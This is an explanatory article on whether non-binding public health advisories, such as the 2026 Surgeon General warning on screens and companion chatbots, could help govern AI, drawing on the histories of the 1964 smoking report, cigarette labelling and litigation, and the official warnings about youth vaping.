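# Public health advisories and other non-binding warnings as tools for governing AI

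## What is a public health advisory, and whom does it bind?

A public health advisory is an official public statement that names an urgent risk and recommends action, without legal force. On 20 May 2026 the Office of the Surgeon General, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), released an advisory about children and screens, *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use*. It covers chatbots along with apps, phones and tablets, and lists companion chatbots, AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, among the newer concerns for teenagers. In its announcement HHS urged technology companies to cut back manipulative design features, and the advisory suggests more specific steps, such as showing a warning before each use and ending autoplay and infinite scroll. These suggestions appear under the heading "Technology Companies can", and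 a chatbot maker that ignores all of them breaks no law.

Such warnings appeal to people who worry about AI because an official can publish one without a vote in Congress or a formal rulemaking, and AI products change faster than statutes do. Some official warnings about other products came before new laws and lawsuits worth billions of dollars, while others had little visible effect.

### The instruments, ranked by force

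The Surgeon General is the US federal government's chief public health spokesperson, and the office publishes reports, calls to action and advisories. HHS's *Reports and Publications* describes a report as a comprehensive review of the science, which experts prepare on the Surgeon General's behalf. A call to action summarizes the science to prompt action on one problem. The list in *Surgeon General's Calls to Action* runs from underage drinking in 2007 to walking in 2015. Advisories are typically shorter than either, and HHS reserves them for problems that it thinks need the public's immediate attention.

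None of these documents has legal force. They differ in how much evidence supports them and how quickly the office can issue them, which matters a good deal for a new product. A full report on chatbots would have to wait for a body of research to review. HHS could include chatbots in an advisory in 2026 on the principle that "we cannot wait for every question to be settled before acting".

Agency guidance does not bind companies either, but they have a reason to follow it that they do not have with an advisory. In guidance, a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the law or intends to use its powers. A company may find another way to comply, but the statute behind the guidance still binds it, and the regulator that wrote the guidance also enforces that statute.

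A warning label is a notice on a product or screen, and in the US only a statute or regulation can make it compulsory. The model is the cigarette label, which Congress required in 1965, about a year after a Surgeon General's report supplied the science on smoking, as Popular Science recounted in *Like cigarettes and alcohol, Surgeon General says social media needs warning labels*.

A recall goes furthest, because it takes a product off the market or sends it back for repair. But companies start most recalls themselves, often under pressure from a regulator, and US agencies can order one only for products that Congress has authorized them to recall.

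| Instrument | Who issues it | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Surgeon General's office | Nothing |
| Call to action | Surgeon General's office | Nothing |
| Surgeon General's report | Surgeon General's office | Nothing |
| Agency guidance | A regulator such as the FDA | Nothing under the guidance itself; obey the statute behind it |
| Compulsory label | Congress, or an agency using power from Congress | Print or display the prescribed warning |
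| Recall | Usually the company, sometimes an agency by order | Repair, replace or withdraw the product, if an agency orders it |

### What the Surgeon General can and cannot do

According to HHS's history of the office, the Surgeon General ran the whole Public Health Service until 1968, and all programme, administrative and financial authority passed through the post. President Lyndon Johnson's 1966 reorganisation plan, which appears as a note to the U.S. Code's *Administration and supervision of Service*, moved all of the Surgeon General's functions to the Secretary of the department and abolished the Office of the Surgeon General. Johnson told Congress that a Secretary who answered for the nation's health programmes needed authority over the Service that ran many of them.

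In 1968 the Secretary put an Assistant Secretary for Health in charge of the Public Health Service, and the Surgeon General became an adviser who also spoke to the public on certain health issues. The Surgeon General's office was restored in 1987 as a staff office under the Assistant Secretary. In 1993 Congress amended the statute to match, replacing "Surgeon General" with "Assistant Secretary for Health" in the sentence about who administers the Service.

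A Surgeon General still oversees the Commissioned Corps, a uniformed service of more than 6,500 health officers, though most of them report to managers at other agencies. The rest of the job consists of speech, and HHS lists its tasks as communicating scientific information, encouraging action on public health and developing strategies. The U.S. Code section *Appointment and tenure of office of Surgeon General; reversion in rank* provides for the President to nominate a member of the Corps with public health training or experience, with the Senate's consent, for a four-year term. It contains nothing about advisories. The authority to publish them comes from the Secretary's general power, under the same Public Health Service Act, to make health information available.

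The Surgeon General cannot order a company to change a product, fine one that refuses, or require a label. Vivek Murthy, Surgeon General under Presidents Obama and Biden, issued an advisory on social media in May 2023. When he decided in June 2024 that the platforms should carry a compulsory warning label, he made the case in an opinion piece in *The New York Times* because, as *Popular Science* noted, only Congress could require one. He did not think a label would be enough, and in the same piece he called for legal protection against online harassment and limits on autoplay and infinite scroll.

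The 2026 advisory came out while the post of surgeon general was vacant. The day before its release, Bloomberg Government reported in *RFK Jr. Taps Haridopolos as Temporary Surgeon General* (2026) that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had asked an HHS official, Stephanie Haridopolos, to take on some of the duties temporarily, after two earlier nominees dropped out before a Senate vote. An HHS spokesperson told The Washington Times (2026) that Haridopolos would promote the office's advisories and guidance under a delegation from the Assistant Secretary for Health. The 1966 plan presumably makes this possible, since it lets the Secretary assign the surgeon general's former functions to any officer of the department. On 30 September 2026, a Senate committee sent a third nominee, the radiologist Nicole Saphier, to the full Senate, according to CBS News' *Senate committee advances Nicole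 Saphier's nomination for surgeon general*.

A vacancy in the Surgeon General's office probably matters more to an advisory than it would to a regulation, because a regulation binds even people who distrust its author, while an advisory depends on their trust. Trust in the office has a political history. KSMU (2024) reported that the National Rifle Association's opposition to Murthy, over his support for a ban on assault weapons, nearly blocked his nomination in 2014, a decade before he issued the office's first advisory on gun violence. *Unnecessary Relics*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Surgeons General have turned from supervisors of medical staff into divisive activists who undermine other public health bodies, and that Congress should dissolve the office. Readers who share that view are unlikely to change their habits because a Surgeon General asks them to.

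### Soft law, in the US and elsewhere

Public health advisories are a form of what lawyers call soft law, which also includes guidance, codes, recommendations and other norms that set expectations but that nobody can enforce directly. The term comes from international law, where governments often sign declarations on matters they would not accept in a binding treaty. Officials can issue soft law quickly, on evidence that would not yet persuade a legislature to act. They can also address parents, schools and companies in one text and revise it when the facts change.

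One drawback of an advisory is that companies can ignore it without penalty. Another is that the official issuing it avoids the checks on binding rules. US agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation and take comments before it binds anyone, and a court can strike it down afterwards. An advisory usually faces neither check.

Soft law can also gain legal consequences, without itself changing, when a body with binding power adopts it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Texas legislators wrote part of it into a 2025 AI statute, which gives a defence to companies that substantially comply with that part and discover a violation through their own internal review.

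Other countries have their own versions of the advisory. The UK has four Chief Medical Officers, one each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, who advise their governments and the public. Their 2016 alcohol guideline recommends not regularly drinking more than 14 units a week, but it does not bind drinkers or brewers. In 2019 they gave precautionary advice on children's screen use, such as leaving phones outside the bedroom at bedtime, but judged the research insufficient to support set time limits.

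The World Health Organization (WHO) can issue both binding and non-binding instruments. Its constitution lets it adopt conventions, which bind the countries that ratify them, and regulations, which bind every member that does not opt out. Most of its advice to the public comes as non-binding recommendations, such as its 2019 guideline that children aged two to four have no more than an hour a day of sedentary screen time.

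### Four routes from a warning to an effect

A statement that binds nobody can still change things in four ways.

- **Users change behaviour.** A warning can tell them of a risk they did not know about, or give a parent or doctor a reason to raise it.
- **Companies change products.** They may fear losing customers, or hope that a voluntary change will head off a compulsory one.
- **Courts use it as evidence.** An official warning can help to prove notice, meaning that somebody had told the company of the risk by a certain date.
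- **Legislators use it as grounds for a law.** The warning gives them an official finding that a problem exists, often with a list of remedies attached.

These routes can work separately. A warning that hardly any user reads may still matter in court, where its date and wording count for more than its audience. People who want an advisory also do not always have users in mind. In *Why it matters that the Surgeon General called firearm violence a public health crisis*, the Association of Health Care Journalists reported hopes that Murthy's firearm advisory would bring more resources, more attention to prevention and some influence on policy.

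### What followed a warning and what the warning caused

It is much easier to list what followed an advisory than to show that the advisory caused it. Officials tend to issue warnings when studies are accumulating, reporters are asking questions and lawyers may already have filed suit, and any of these can influence users, companies and legislators without an advisory. For example, Seattle's public school system sued the big social media platforms a few months before Murthy's May 2023 advisory, so the advisory may have influenced later cases but cannot have prompted that one.

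The same difficulty applies to the 2026 screen advisory. HHS recommends that schools keep phones away from pupils for the whole school day, and also describes similar steps that schools and states already take. If more schools adopt such bans in 2027, an observer who looks only at the dates will credit the advisory with a trend that began before it.

An advisory's effect can be hard to isolate even when the outcome is good. HHS's list of disease prevention documents includes a 1982 advisory on salicylates, the drug family that aspirin belongs to, and Reye syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that mostly strikes children recovering from a viral infection. Reported US cases fell steeply over the 1980s. But they had peaked in 1980, when federal disease investigators were already publishing cautions about aspirin, and from 1986 aspirin packets had to carry a warning label. The advisory very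 likely helped, but the decline alone doesn't show how much.

Apparent failures are no easier to interpret. In 2001 Surgeon General David Satcher called for major steps against obesity. The San Juan Daily Star's *A Half Century of Surgeon General Warnings* reports that the share of Americans with obesity rose from 30% to 42% between 1999 and 2017. Satcher's call may have had no effect, or the rate might have risen faster without it. We can't tell which, because we can't observe what would have happened without the call.

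The effect of a national warning is hard to measure because it reaches everybody in the country at about the same time, leaving no unwarned group for comparison. Researchers can partly get around this by comparing the population with people in another country whom the warning missed, or by looking for a break in a trend at the date of publication. Experiments that show a warning to only some participants can clearly measure its effect on users, but not on courts or legislatures. For those, the best evidence is usually a bill, ruling or internal company memo that cites the advisory. A citation proves that somebody used the warning, but not that the legislator would have voted differently, or the company would have kept its old design, without it.

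News coverage complicates all of these methods because it can be a rival explanation or part of the advisory's effect. Stories that ran before an advisory, and perhaps prompted it, may have caused the changes that followed. Stories about the advisory are one of the ways it works, since most people presumably learn of it from the news without reading it. A study that controls for all coverage will therefore underestimate the advisory's effect, while one that controls for none will attribute to it changes that the earlier stories caused.

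## What did the 1964 report on smoking set in motion?

People who argue that official warnings work usually point to cigarettes, as Murthy did when he asked Congress for a label on social media. Smoking is also the case with the longest record, so researchers have had decades to try to separate the effect of the 1964 Surgeon General's report from the effects of later events.

In 1959, five years before the report, Surgeon General Leroy Burney declared smoking the principal factor in the rise of lung cancer. He published the statement in a medical journal and sent it to state health officers and the American Medical Association, but the public hardly noticed, according to *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Consumption Data* shows that Americans smoked 2.4% more cigarettes per adult in 1960 than in 1959. The 1964 report,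 by a committee under Burney's successor, Luther Terry, reached much the same conclusion about lung cancer. The main difference was how Terry had the evidence judged and how he announced the result.

### How the committee judged causation

Terry set up the committee in 1962, at President Kennedy's request, and drew its ten members from a list of about 150 physicians and scientists. Medical associations, health charities, several federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, could each veto any name without giving a reason. Terry also excluded anyone who had already taken a public position on smoking. These rules made it hard for the companies to claim that their opponents had packed the panel. The members reviewed over 7,000 articles with the help of more than 150 consultants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*,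 and did no new research.

Nobody could assign people at random to smoke for thirty years, so the human evidence consisted of associations, and the industry insisted that statistics alone could not prove a cause. The committee agreed on that point. In *Criteria for Judgment*, the report's chapter on method, it wrote that "statistical methods cannot establish proof of a causal relationship" and that causation was a matter of judgment. It named five things to weigh, none of them enough alone. An association is consistent if different investigators find it in different groups of people, and strong if the disease is many times more common among those exposed. It is specific to the extent that the exposure goes with one disease and not with many. The exposure has to come before the disease (the committee called this the temporal relationship), and the association should be coherent with whatever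 else scientists know about the disease.

The link between smoking and lung cancer easily met most of these criteria. Among 180,000 older men whom the American Cancer Society followed in the 1950s, heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar nonsmokers. Studies of British doctors and American veterans gave similar results. Specificity was harder to establish, since smokers also die more often of other diseases. But no member of the committee assumed that a disease must have a single cause, and the committee used "cause" to mean only a significant and effective link.

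Surgeon General Luther Terry released the report on Saturday 11 January 1964, to limit its effect on the stock market and get coverage in the Sunday papers. About 200 reporters had an hour to study it behind closed doors before they could question him. The committee had found that smoking causes lung cancer in men, with weaker evidence that it does so in women, and that smokers' death rate was 70% higher than non-smokers'. It also called for "appropriate remedial action" without specifying any. Terry had planned a second phase to recommend measures, but it was never fully carried out, which left the choice of remedy to others.

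### A label the industry could accept

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acted first. Within about six months it had held hearings and issued a rule, citing the committee's findings as grounds. Of the report's effects, this one has the firmest evidence of causation. Ravech (1964), in *Trade Regulation*, explained the FTC's reasoning that an advertiser who describes the pleasures of a hazardous product without disclosing its dangers is deceiving the buyer. The rule would have required every pack and every advertisement to disclose the health risk from 1 January 1965. According to a history on the website of the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the FTC had in mind a warning that smoking is "dangerous to health" and "may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

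The FTC's legal authority to make the cigarette rule was uncertain. It had adopted its procedure for industry-wide rules only in 1963, and its earlier rules covered sleeping bags, dry cell batteries and binoculars. The tobacco industry's representative told the hearing that the commission had no power to make the cigarette rule. Ravech thought the courts would probably side with the FTC, but they never had to decide. On 19 August 1964 the House Commerce Committee asked the FTC to hold off for six months, and the FTC agreed within days.

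Congress then wrote its own label in the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The warning did not mention cancer or death, and the act did not require it in advertisements. The act also barred anyone from requiring a different health statement on the pack, and barred the FTC from new action on cigarette advertising for four years. In exchange for a mild warning, the industry escaped a stronger federal rule and any labels the states might have chosen.

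The historian Stephen Mihm, drawing on Allan Brandt's history of the tobacco industry, writes in the Butler Eagle's *Social media labels would be worse than cigarette labels* that lobbyists helped friendly members of Congress draft the wording of the cigarette warning. He adds that the companies' lawyers saw a further advantage in the warning, because a smoker who had seen it on every pack would struggle to persuade a jury that nobody had warned her.

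Mihm, who was arguing against Murthy's proposal, overstates the case in two places. He writes that smoking had hit new highs by 1966. Americans did smoke more cigarettes that year than in 1963, 541 billion against 524 billion, but the population had grown, and the number per adult was still slightly lower. He also writes that the 1965 act effectively stopped smokers from suing, but the Supreme Court later held that it had not. A 1969 law did block some of their claims.

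The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969 strengthened the warning on cigarette packs to say that the Surgeon General had determined smoking to be dangerous, and it banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. The ban also ended broadcasters' obligation to give antismoking messages free airtime. That obligation dated from 1967, when the lawyer John Banzhaf persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to apply its fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to air contrasting views on controversial questions, to cigarette advertisements. The three largest networks ran 1,300 antismoking messages in 1968. Consumption fell from 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970, then rose to 4,148 by 1973.

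### What the federal label blocked in court

The 1969 act also widened the clause on preemption, the rule that lets a federal law block state laws or state-law claims on the same matter. Rose Cipollone, who had started smoking in 1942, tested the clause when she sued three cigarette makers in 1983. She died of lung cancer the next year, and her family continued the case. The jury found that one of the companies, Liggett, had failed in its duty to warn before 1966. But it also found that Cipollone had knowingly taken the risk and assigned her 80% of the responsibility, so her estate received nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises in its advertising.

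In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the Supreme Court decided which claims the two acts allowed. Seven justices agreed that the 1965 act blocked no damages suits, because it only stopped legislatures and agencies from requiring other statements. The 1969 act, however, ruled out any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" that state law might impose on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, reasoned that a damages award can impose a requirement just as a statute can. Judges therefore had to ask, for each claim, what duty the company had allegedly broken.

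| Claim about conduct after the 1969 act | Blocked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | Yes | The duty is a state requirement about advertising, based on smoking and health |
| Advertising played down the danger and so neutralized the label | Yes | The duty is a state prohibition of the same kind |
| The company broke an express promise | No | The company took on that duty itself |
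| The company lied about material facts | No | The duty not to deceive is a general one, not based on smoking and health |
| The company hid facts it had to disclose by means other than advertising | No | The duty does not concern advertising or promotion |
| Companies conspired to commit fraud | No | The duty not to conspire is also a general one |

Three other justices would have blocked none of these claims and two would have blocked all of them, so Stevens's middle position decided the outcome. A smoker could no longer win by arguing that advertisements after 1969 should have warned her more plainly, but she could still win by proving that the company lied. The Court relied on the same distinction in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008) to let smokers pursue a claim that a company had deceived them about "light" cigarettes.

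Proving that a company lied requires evidence of what it knew. Cipollone's lawyers had obtained some internal documents, and in the 1990s far more came out through an employee of an industry law firm and through new lawsuits. Between 1993 and 1998 almost every state sued to recover what its Medicaid programme had spent on sick smokers. The jury in Cipollone's case had blamed the smoker for choosing to smoke, but that argument was harder to use against a state. Four states settled separately. In 1998 the other 46 and the District of Columbia signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the companies were to pay $206 billion over the first 25 years, end billboard advertising and branded merchandise, and make their internal documents public.

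The 1964 report helped supply the medical case for the states' suits, but smokers had been using it in their own suits for decades and losing. The states seem to have succeeded mainly because they had the tobacco companies' internal documents and pooled their resources.

### How many cigarettes did the report prevent?

Consumption fell from 4,345 cigarettes per adult in 1963 to 4,194 in 1964, a drop of 3.5%. Researchers usually measure consumption this way, using production, tax and sales records and the census, so the figure doesn't depend on smokers' honesty. However, it doesn't distinguish between one smoker quitting and several cutting down.

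That understates the change, because consumption had been rising. It grew by about 1.6% a year from 1959 to 1963, and at that pace it would have reached roughly 4,415 in 1964, about 5% more than the actual number. Economists have estimated the effect more carefully, using regressions that account for price and other influences. The Surgeon General's 1989 report reviewed their work in a chapter called *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*. Most of them found drops of 3 to 8% in years of major smoking news. Many concluded that the effect soon wore off, though some found a lasting shift. In 1966 consumption per adult was still about 6% below the earlier trend, but only 1.3% below its 1963 level. Nobody knows whether that trend would have continued.

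The best-known long-run estimates come from the economist Kenneth Warner. He fitted a regression to cigarette consumption per adult from 1947 to 1987, using price, measures of antismoking activity and, because smoking is addictive, the previous year's consumption. To estimate how much Americans would have smoked if the whole antismoking campaign had never happened, he then added back each year's apparent reduction from antismoking activity, including the part carried over from earlier years.

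Warner (1989), in *Effects of the antismoking campaign*, concluded that without the campaign, cigarette consumption per adult in 1987 would have been 79 to 89% higher, or about 5,720 to 6,040 cigarettes instead of the actual 3,197. The lower estimate uses actual cigarette prices, so Warner attributed the gap of roughly 2,500 cigarettes to publicity. The higher estimate holds real prices at their 1963 level, on the view that legislators raised taxes because of the health evidence, and adds only about 320 cigarettes.

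"Publicity" here covers nearly everything except price, including the report, the broadcast messages, the growing dislike of other people's smoke, and even the industry's own response, so the 79% can't be the effect of one document. The figure of 6,000 cigarettes a year per person is also hypothetical. Warner did check the result by another method, comparing the share of each generation that smoked with the share he would have expected without a campaign. The comparison matters most for women. Their smoking rate stayed roughly level from 1964 to the late 1970s, but it had been following men's rising rate a few decades behind, so he expected it to keep rising without a campaign. Of women born in the 1950s, 32% smoked in 1985, against the 54% he expected. In all, he estimated 56 million smokers in 1985 instead of 91 million. The 1989 review found that the two methods broadly agreed, but advised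 reading the generational figures only as a sign of a substantial effect, because they relied on so many assumptions.

Later estimates of tobacco control's effect are larger still. *Impact of tobacco control on adult per capita cigarette consumption* (Warner, Sexton and colleagues, 2014) models smoking as a habit that spreads slowly at first, then fast, then levels off. It concludes that consumption in 2011 would have been nearly five times higher without tobacco control. The longer such a projection runs, the more it depends on the assumption that nothing else would have put people off smoking. *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths*, by the biostatistician Theodore Holford and colleagues, estimates that tobacco control prevented 8.0 million early deaths between 1964 and 2012, while smoking still caused 17.7 million. Holford said in The Christian Science Monitor's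 *Antismoking crusade has saved 8 million lives in 50 years, study says* that only 11% of tobacco deaths were prevented in the first decade, compared with nearly half by the end of the period. The delay is partly because smoking takes decades to kill.

About 40% of American adults smoked in 1964, including 53% of men. Fifty years later the adult rate was about 20%, and by 2022 it was below 12%, according to the federal health interview survey.

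### Did the Surgeon General's warning cut smoking?

People who credit "the Surgeon General's warning" with that decline often don't distinguish the report from the label on the pack. CDC data on yearly changes in cigarettes per adult give some idea of how each compares with other events.

| Year | Event | Change on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | News coverage of studies linking smoking to cancer | −6.1% |
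| 1964 | Surgeon General's report | −3.5% |
| 1966 | First label on packs | +0.7% |
| 1969 | Antismoking messages on television and radio | −4.6% |
| 1971 | Broadcast advertising ban | +1.3% |
| 1983 | Federal cigarette tax doubles | −6.7% |
| 1999 | First full year after the settlement | −7.6% |

These raw changes don't account for other events in those years. But consumption fell more in 1954, in response to news reports alone, than in 1964. It rose in the year the label appeared, although the label was a small line of text, much weaker than the picture warnings researchers have since tested in trials. The two largest falls came when cigarettes became more expensive, in 1983 because of the tax and in 1999 because the companies raised prices to pay for the settlement.

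The 1964 report probably led to some of the later cigarette tax increases, so taxes aren't a wholly separate explanation for the decline in smoking. States kept raising cigarette taxes for eight years after the report came out, and Warner treated this as partly a response to the health evidence. Price also can't explain the whole decline, because consumption per adult fell by 7% from 1973 to 1980 even though the real price of cigarettes fell between the early 1970s and 1980.

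Smoke-free laws are harder to trace to the 1964 report. Arizona passed the first state restrictions in 1973, and consumption fell as such laws spread. But economists who studied the early laws doubted that they caused the decline, since legislators find it easier to restrict smoking when fewer of their voters smoke. Later Surgeon General's reports probably did help the laws spread. The 1986 report concluded that other people's smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers, which made smoking more than a private choice. Between 1985 and 1988 the number of communities with restrictions almost quadrupled, to over 300, though some had acted before the report appeared.

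CDC concedes that it is hard to tell how much any single measure contributed. The 1964 report appears to have cut smoking by around 5% for a year or two and prompted the FTC's rule. It probably also made the later taxes, laws and lawsuits easier to win, though nobody has managed to estimate by how much.

The people best placed to use the information responded most. Warner (2004) recalled in a memo on the campaign that college graduates and people who had not finished high school smoked at similar rates in the early 1960s. By the mid-1970s the rates differed by nearly ten percentage points, because graduates had quit while smoking among the least educated had hardly changed. Many other smokers switched to low-tar cigarettes instead of quitting. These cigarettes grew from 4% of the market in 1970 to 56% in 1981, helped by advertising that implied they were safer. The 1989 reviewers could not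 say whether switching had helped smokers, and in 2006 a federal judge found that tobacco companies had misled the public about the risks.

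## What happened after the official warnings about vaping?

Vaping, like smoking, can be used to test what an official warning can add, but it has a shorter history and better data. An e-cigarette, or vape, heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine, and the user inhales the aerosol. Two Surgeons General warned about young people vaping, one in December 2016 and the other in December 2018. The federal National Youth Tobacco Survey has asked pupils about vaping every year since 2011, so we can compare how many were vaping before and after each warning.

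The FDA also had stronger legal authority than the FTC had in 1964. Under a 2009 statute, nobody may sell a tobacco product introduced since February 2007 until the FDA finds it "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In 2016 the FDA declared e-cigarettes to be tobacco products. According to Justice Samuel Alito's opinion for the Supreme Court in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), this made it illegal to keep selling most of them, but the FDA delayed enforcement for two to three years so that companies could apply for authorization. It then moved the August 2018 deadline to 2022, according to PBS's *FDA calls teen vaping an epidemic, weighs bans on flavored e-cigarettes*. In the meantime, almost every e-cigarette company could stay in business only because the FDA was not enforcing the law.

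### A report, a threat and an advisory

Murthy published his report on vaping among young people in December 2016. The share of high-school pupils who had vaped in the past 30 days fell from 16.0% in 2015 to 11.3% in 2016, but pupils answered the 2016 survey months before the report came out, so it can't explain the fall. The rate was 11.7% in 2017 and 20.8% in 2018. Murthy's successor, Jerome Adams, said that youth vaping had "skyrocketed" in the two years since the first warning, as Flaherty and Owen (2018) reported in *'Epidemic' of dangerous youth e-cigarette, vaping use, surgeon general declares*.

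Much of that surge probably came from JUUL, a small device that looks like a USB drive and is easy to hide. JUUL Labs launched it in 2015, and sales rose 600% during 2016 and 2017. One JUUL pod holds about as much nicotine as a pack of 20 cigarettes, in a form that irritates the throat less. About two-thirds of JUUL users aged 15 to 24 didn't know that the product always contained nicotine.

The FDA acted before Adams did. On 12 September 2018 its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, called youth vaping an epidemic in his *Statement on New Steps to Address Epidemic of Youth E-Cigarette Use*. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the agency had issued 1,300 warning letters and fines to shops caught selling to minors in undercover checks. Gottlieb also gave five manufacturers, with 97% of the market between them, 60 days to produce plans for cutting youth use. If the plans fell short, the FDA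 would reconsider the extended deadline, according to letters quoted in FDA Law Blog's *Gottlieb to E-Cigarette Manufacturers* (2018). Without the extension, the companies' products would be illegal to sell.

JUUL responded on 13 November by ending shop sales of its mango, fruit, creme and cucumber pods and closing its Facebook and Instagram accounts. It kept selling the pods online to buyers who passed an age check. Two days later the FDA proposed to let shops sell flavoured e-cigarettes only in areas closed to teenagers. KFF Health News noted in *FDA Cracks Down On Tobacco Products* that this was milder than the ban the FDA had threatened while pressing JUUL and others to drop marketing that might appeal to minors.

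JUUL had pulled those flavours from shops five weeks before Adams issued his advisory on 18 December, so the advisory cannot have caused the withdrawal. AP's *US surgeon general warns of teen risks from e-cigarettes* (2018) described the withdrawal as voluntary, but JUUL made it under threat from the FDA.

The Surgeon General's 2018 advisory on youth vaping was the first on a tobacco issue, according to the cancer charity network ACS CAN in *Nation's Top Doctor Issues Advisory on "Epidemic" of Youth E-Cigarette Use* (2018). Adams (2018), in *Surgeon General's Advisory on E-cigarette Use Among Youth*, named JUUL, which then had about 70% of the market, and made separate requests of parents, teachers, health professionals and states. He urged states to restrict young people's access to flavoured products, license retailers and use prices to discourage vaping, but he asked nothing of manufacturers.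 Two days after the advisory, Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, bought 35% of JUUL for $12.8 billion. The two companies must have been negotiating before the advisory, but it evidently didn't deter Altria.

| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Murthy's report on youth vaping | None |
| 12 September 2018 | FDA demands plans from five makers | None in the letters, but the FDA could enforce the statute |
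| 13 November 2018 | JUUL takes four flavours out of shops | Voluntary |
| 18 December 2018 | Adams's advisory names JUUL | None |
| From August 2019 | Federal warnings about lung injuries | None |
| October and November 2019 | JUUL ends online sales of the four flavours, then all sales of mint | Voluntary |
| 20 December 2019 | Federal purchase age rises from 18 to 21 | Statute |
| 6 February 2020 | FDA begins enforcement against flavoured cartridges | Statute |
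| 2021 to 2023 | JUUL settles with states and private plaintiffs | Binding on JUUL |

### Where youth vaping went

| Survey year | High-school pupils who vaped in the past 30 days |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7% |
| 2018 | 20.8% |
| 2019 | 27.5% |
| 2020 | 19.6% |
| 2021 | 11.3% (many answered from home, so not comparable) |
| 2022 | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 10.0% |
| 2024 | 7.8% |
| 2025 | 7.1% |

The 2024 figure comes from Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues, in *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, and the 2025 figure from FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* (2026). The fall between those two years may be only sampling noise, because the 2024 figure is within the margin of 6.3% to 8.1% that *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) gives for 2025. The longer decline is much too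 large to be noise.

In the first survey after the advisory, conducted from February to May 2019, youth vaping was almost seven percentage points higher than in the previous survey, which had ended in spring 2018. Some of that rise must have happened before the advisory in December. The advisory may also have slowed the growth, but one survey a year can't show that. We can say only that youth vaping didn't fall in the months after the advisory.

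The vaping rate had fallen by more than a quarter by the next survey, which ran from January to March 2020. By then JUUL had withdrawn its remaining sweet flavours and its mint pods, under pressure from a White House promise in September 2019 to remove flavoured e-cigarettes from the market. The press had also spent the autumn reporting on vapers in intensive care. The new purchase age had been in force for less than a month when the survey began, and the FDA started enforcing against flavoured cartridges only halfway through it, so neither can explain much of that first drop, though they might well have helped to keep the rate down afterwards.

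Organizations that work on youth vaping tend to credit their own kind of work for its decline. In *New Federal Study Highlights Progress on Youth E-Cigarette Use* (2026), the anti-tobacco charity Truth Initiative points to years of public education and help with quitting, including its own. In *National Youth Tobacco Survey* (2026), the FDA cites its prevention campaign, "The Real Cost", and its enforcement. The agency also noted in a 2024 decision that youth vaping had declined from its 2019 peak as enforcement increased, but this shows only that the two happened at the same time.

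There is better evidence that enforcement changed which products teenagers used. In January 2020 the FDA said it would prioritise enforcement against cartridges, such as JUUL pods, in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. Teenagers then moved to disposable e-cigarettes in the same sweet flavours. In the 2025 survey, 66.3% of pupils who vaped used disposables and 12.0% used pods or cartridges, and the most popular brand was Geek Bar, a disposable. Almost nine in ten used flavoured products. Seaman Jones and colleagues point out that manufacturers keep introducing new brands and flavours in breach of federal rules. So even the power to remove products worked only on those the FDA pursued, and it pursued JUUL first because JUUL was the market leader.

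Congress raised the purchase age to 21 through a spending bill that President Trump signed on 20 December 2019. Adams had urged states to limit sales to young people, but he had not asked for a higher purchase age. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia had already set the age at 21, and the Institute of Medicine had estimated in 2015 that doing so nationally would cut smoking. JUUL and Altria also supported the bill. The advisory may have made a popular measure slightly easier to pass.

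Legal action against JUUL had also started earlier, with private plaintiffs suing by April 2018 and the Massachusetts attorney general opening an investigation that July. North Carolina was the first state to settle, for $40 million in 2021. In September 2022 JUUL agreed to pay $438.5 million to more than 30 states and territories. It then settled more than 5,000 private and local-government cases, reportedly for about $1.7 billion, and in April 2023 it agreed to pay $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia. The states also obtained limits on marketing to young people, as they had in the 1998 tobacco settlement.

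An advisory can help prove in such cases that a company knew of a risk, but much of the states' case against JUUL concerned the young models and stylish advertisements of its 2015 launch. Neither of the Surgeon General's documents existed then, so they could not show what the company knew at the time. JUUL's own conduct and documents, and the number of teenagers who had started using its product, better explain the settlements.

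### When the warning was too broad

In the summer of 2019, doctors in Wisconsin and Illinois began reporting severe lung damage in previously healthy young people, all of whom had vaped. CDC, which led the federal investigation, did not know which substance was responsible. By early September it was advising people to consider not using e-cigarettes while it investigated, but it told people who had quit smoking by vaping not to go back to cigarettes.

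A more specific suspected cause had already emerged on 5 September, when New York's health department announced that it had found high levels of vitamin E acetate, an oily additive, in nearly all the cannabis cartridges it had tested from patients. Illicit sellers used the oil to dilute THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. Later that month CDC reported that 77% of the patients with known vaping histories had vaped THC, while 16% said they had vaped only nicotine. CDC began to single out THC products in its advice but kept its general caution about vaping.

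CDC scientists announced on 8 November that they had found vitamin E acetate in lung fluid from all 29 patients they tested. A larger comparison in December found it in 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people. CDC dropped its general advice against vaping in January 2020 and told people to avoid THC products, particularly from informal sources. By 18 February the outbreak had put 2,807 people in hospital and killed 68 of them.

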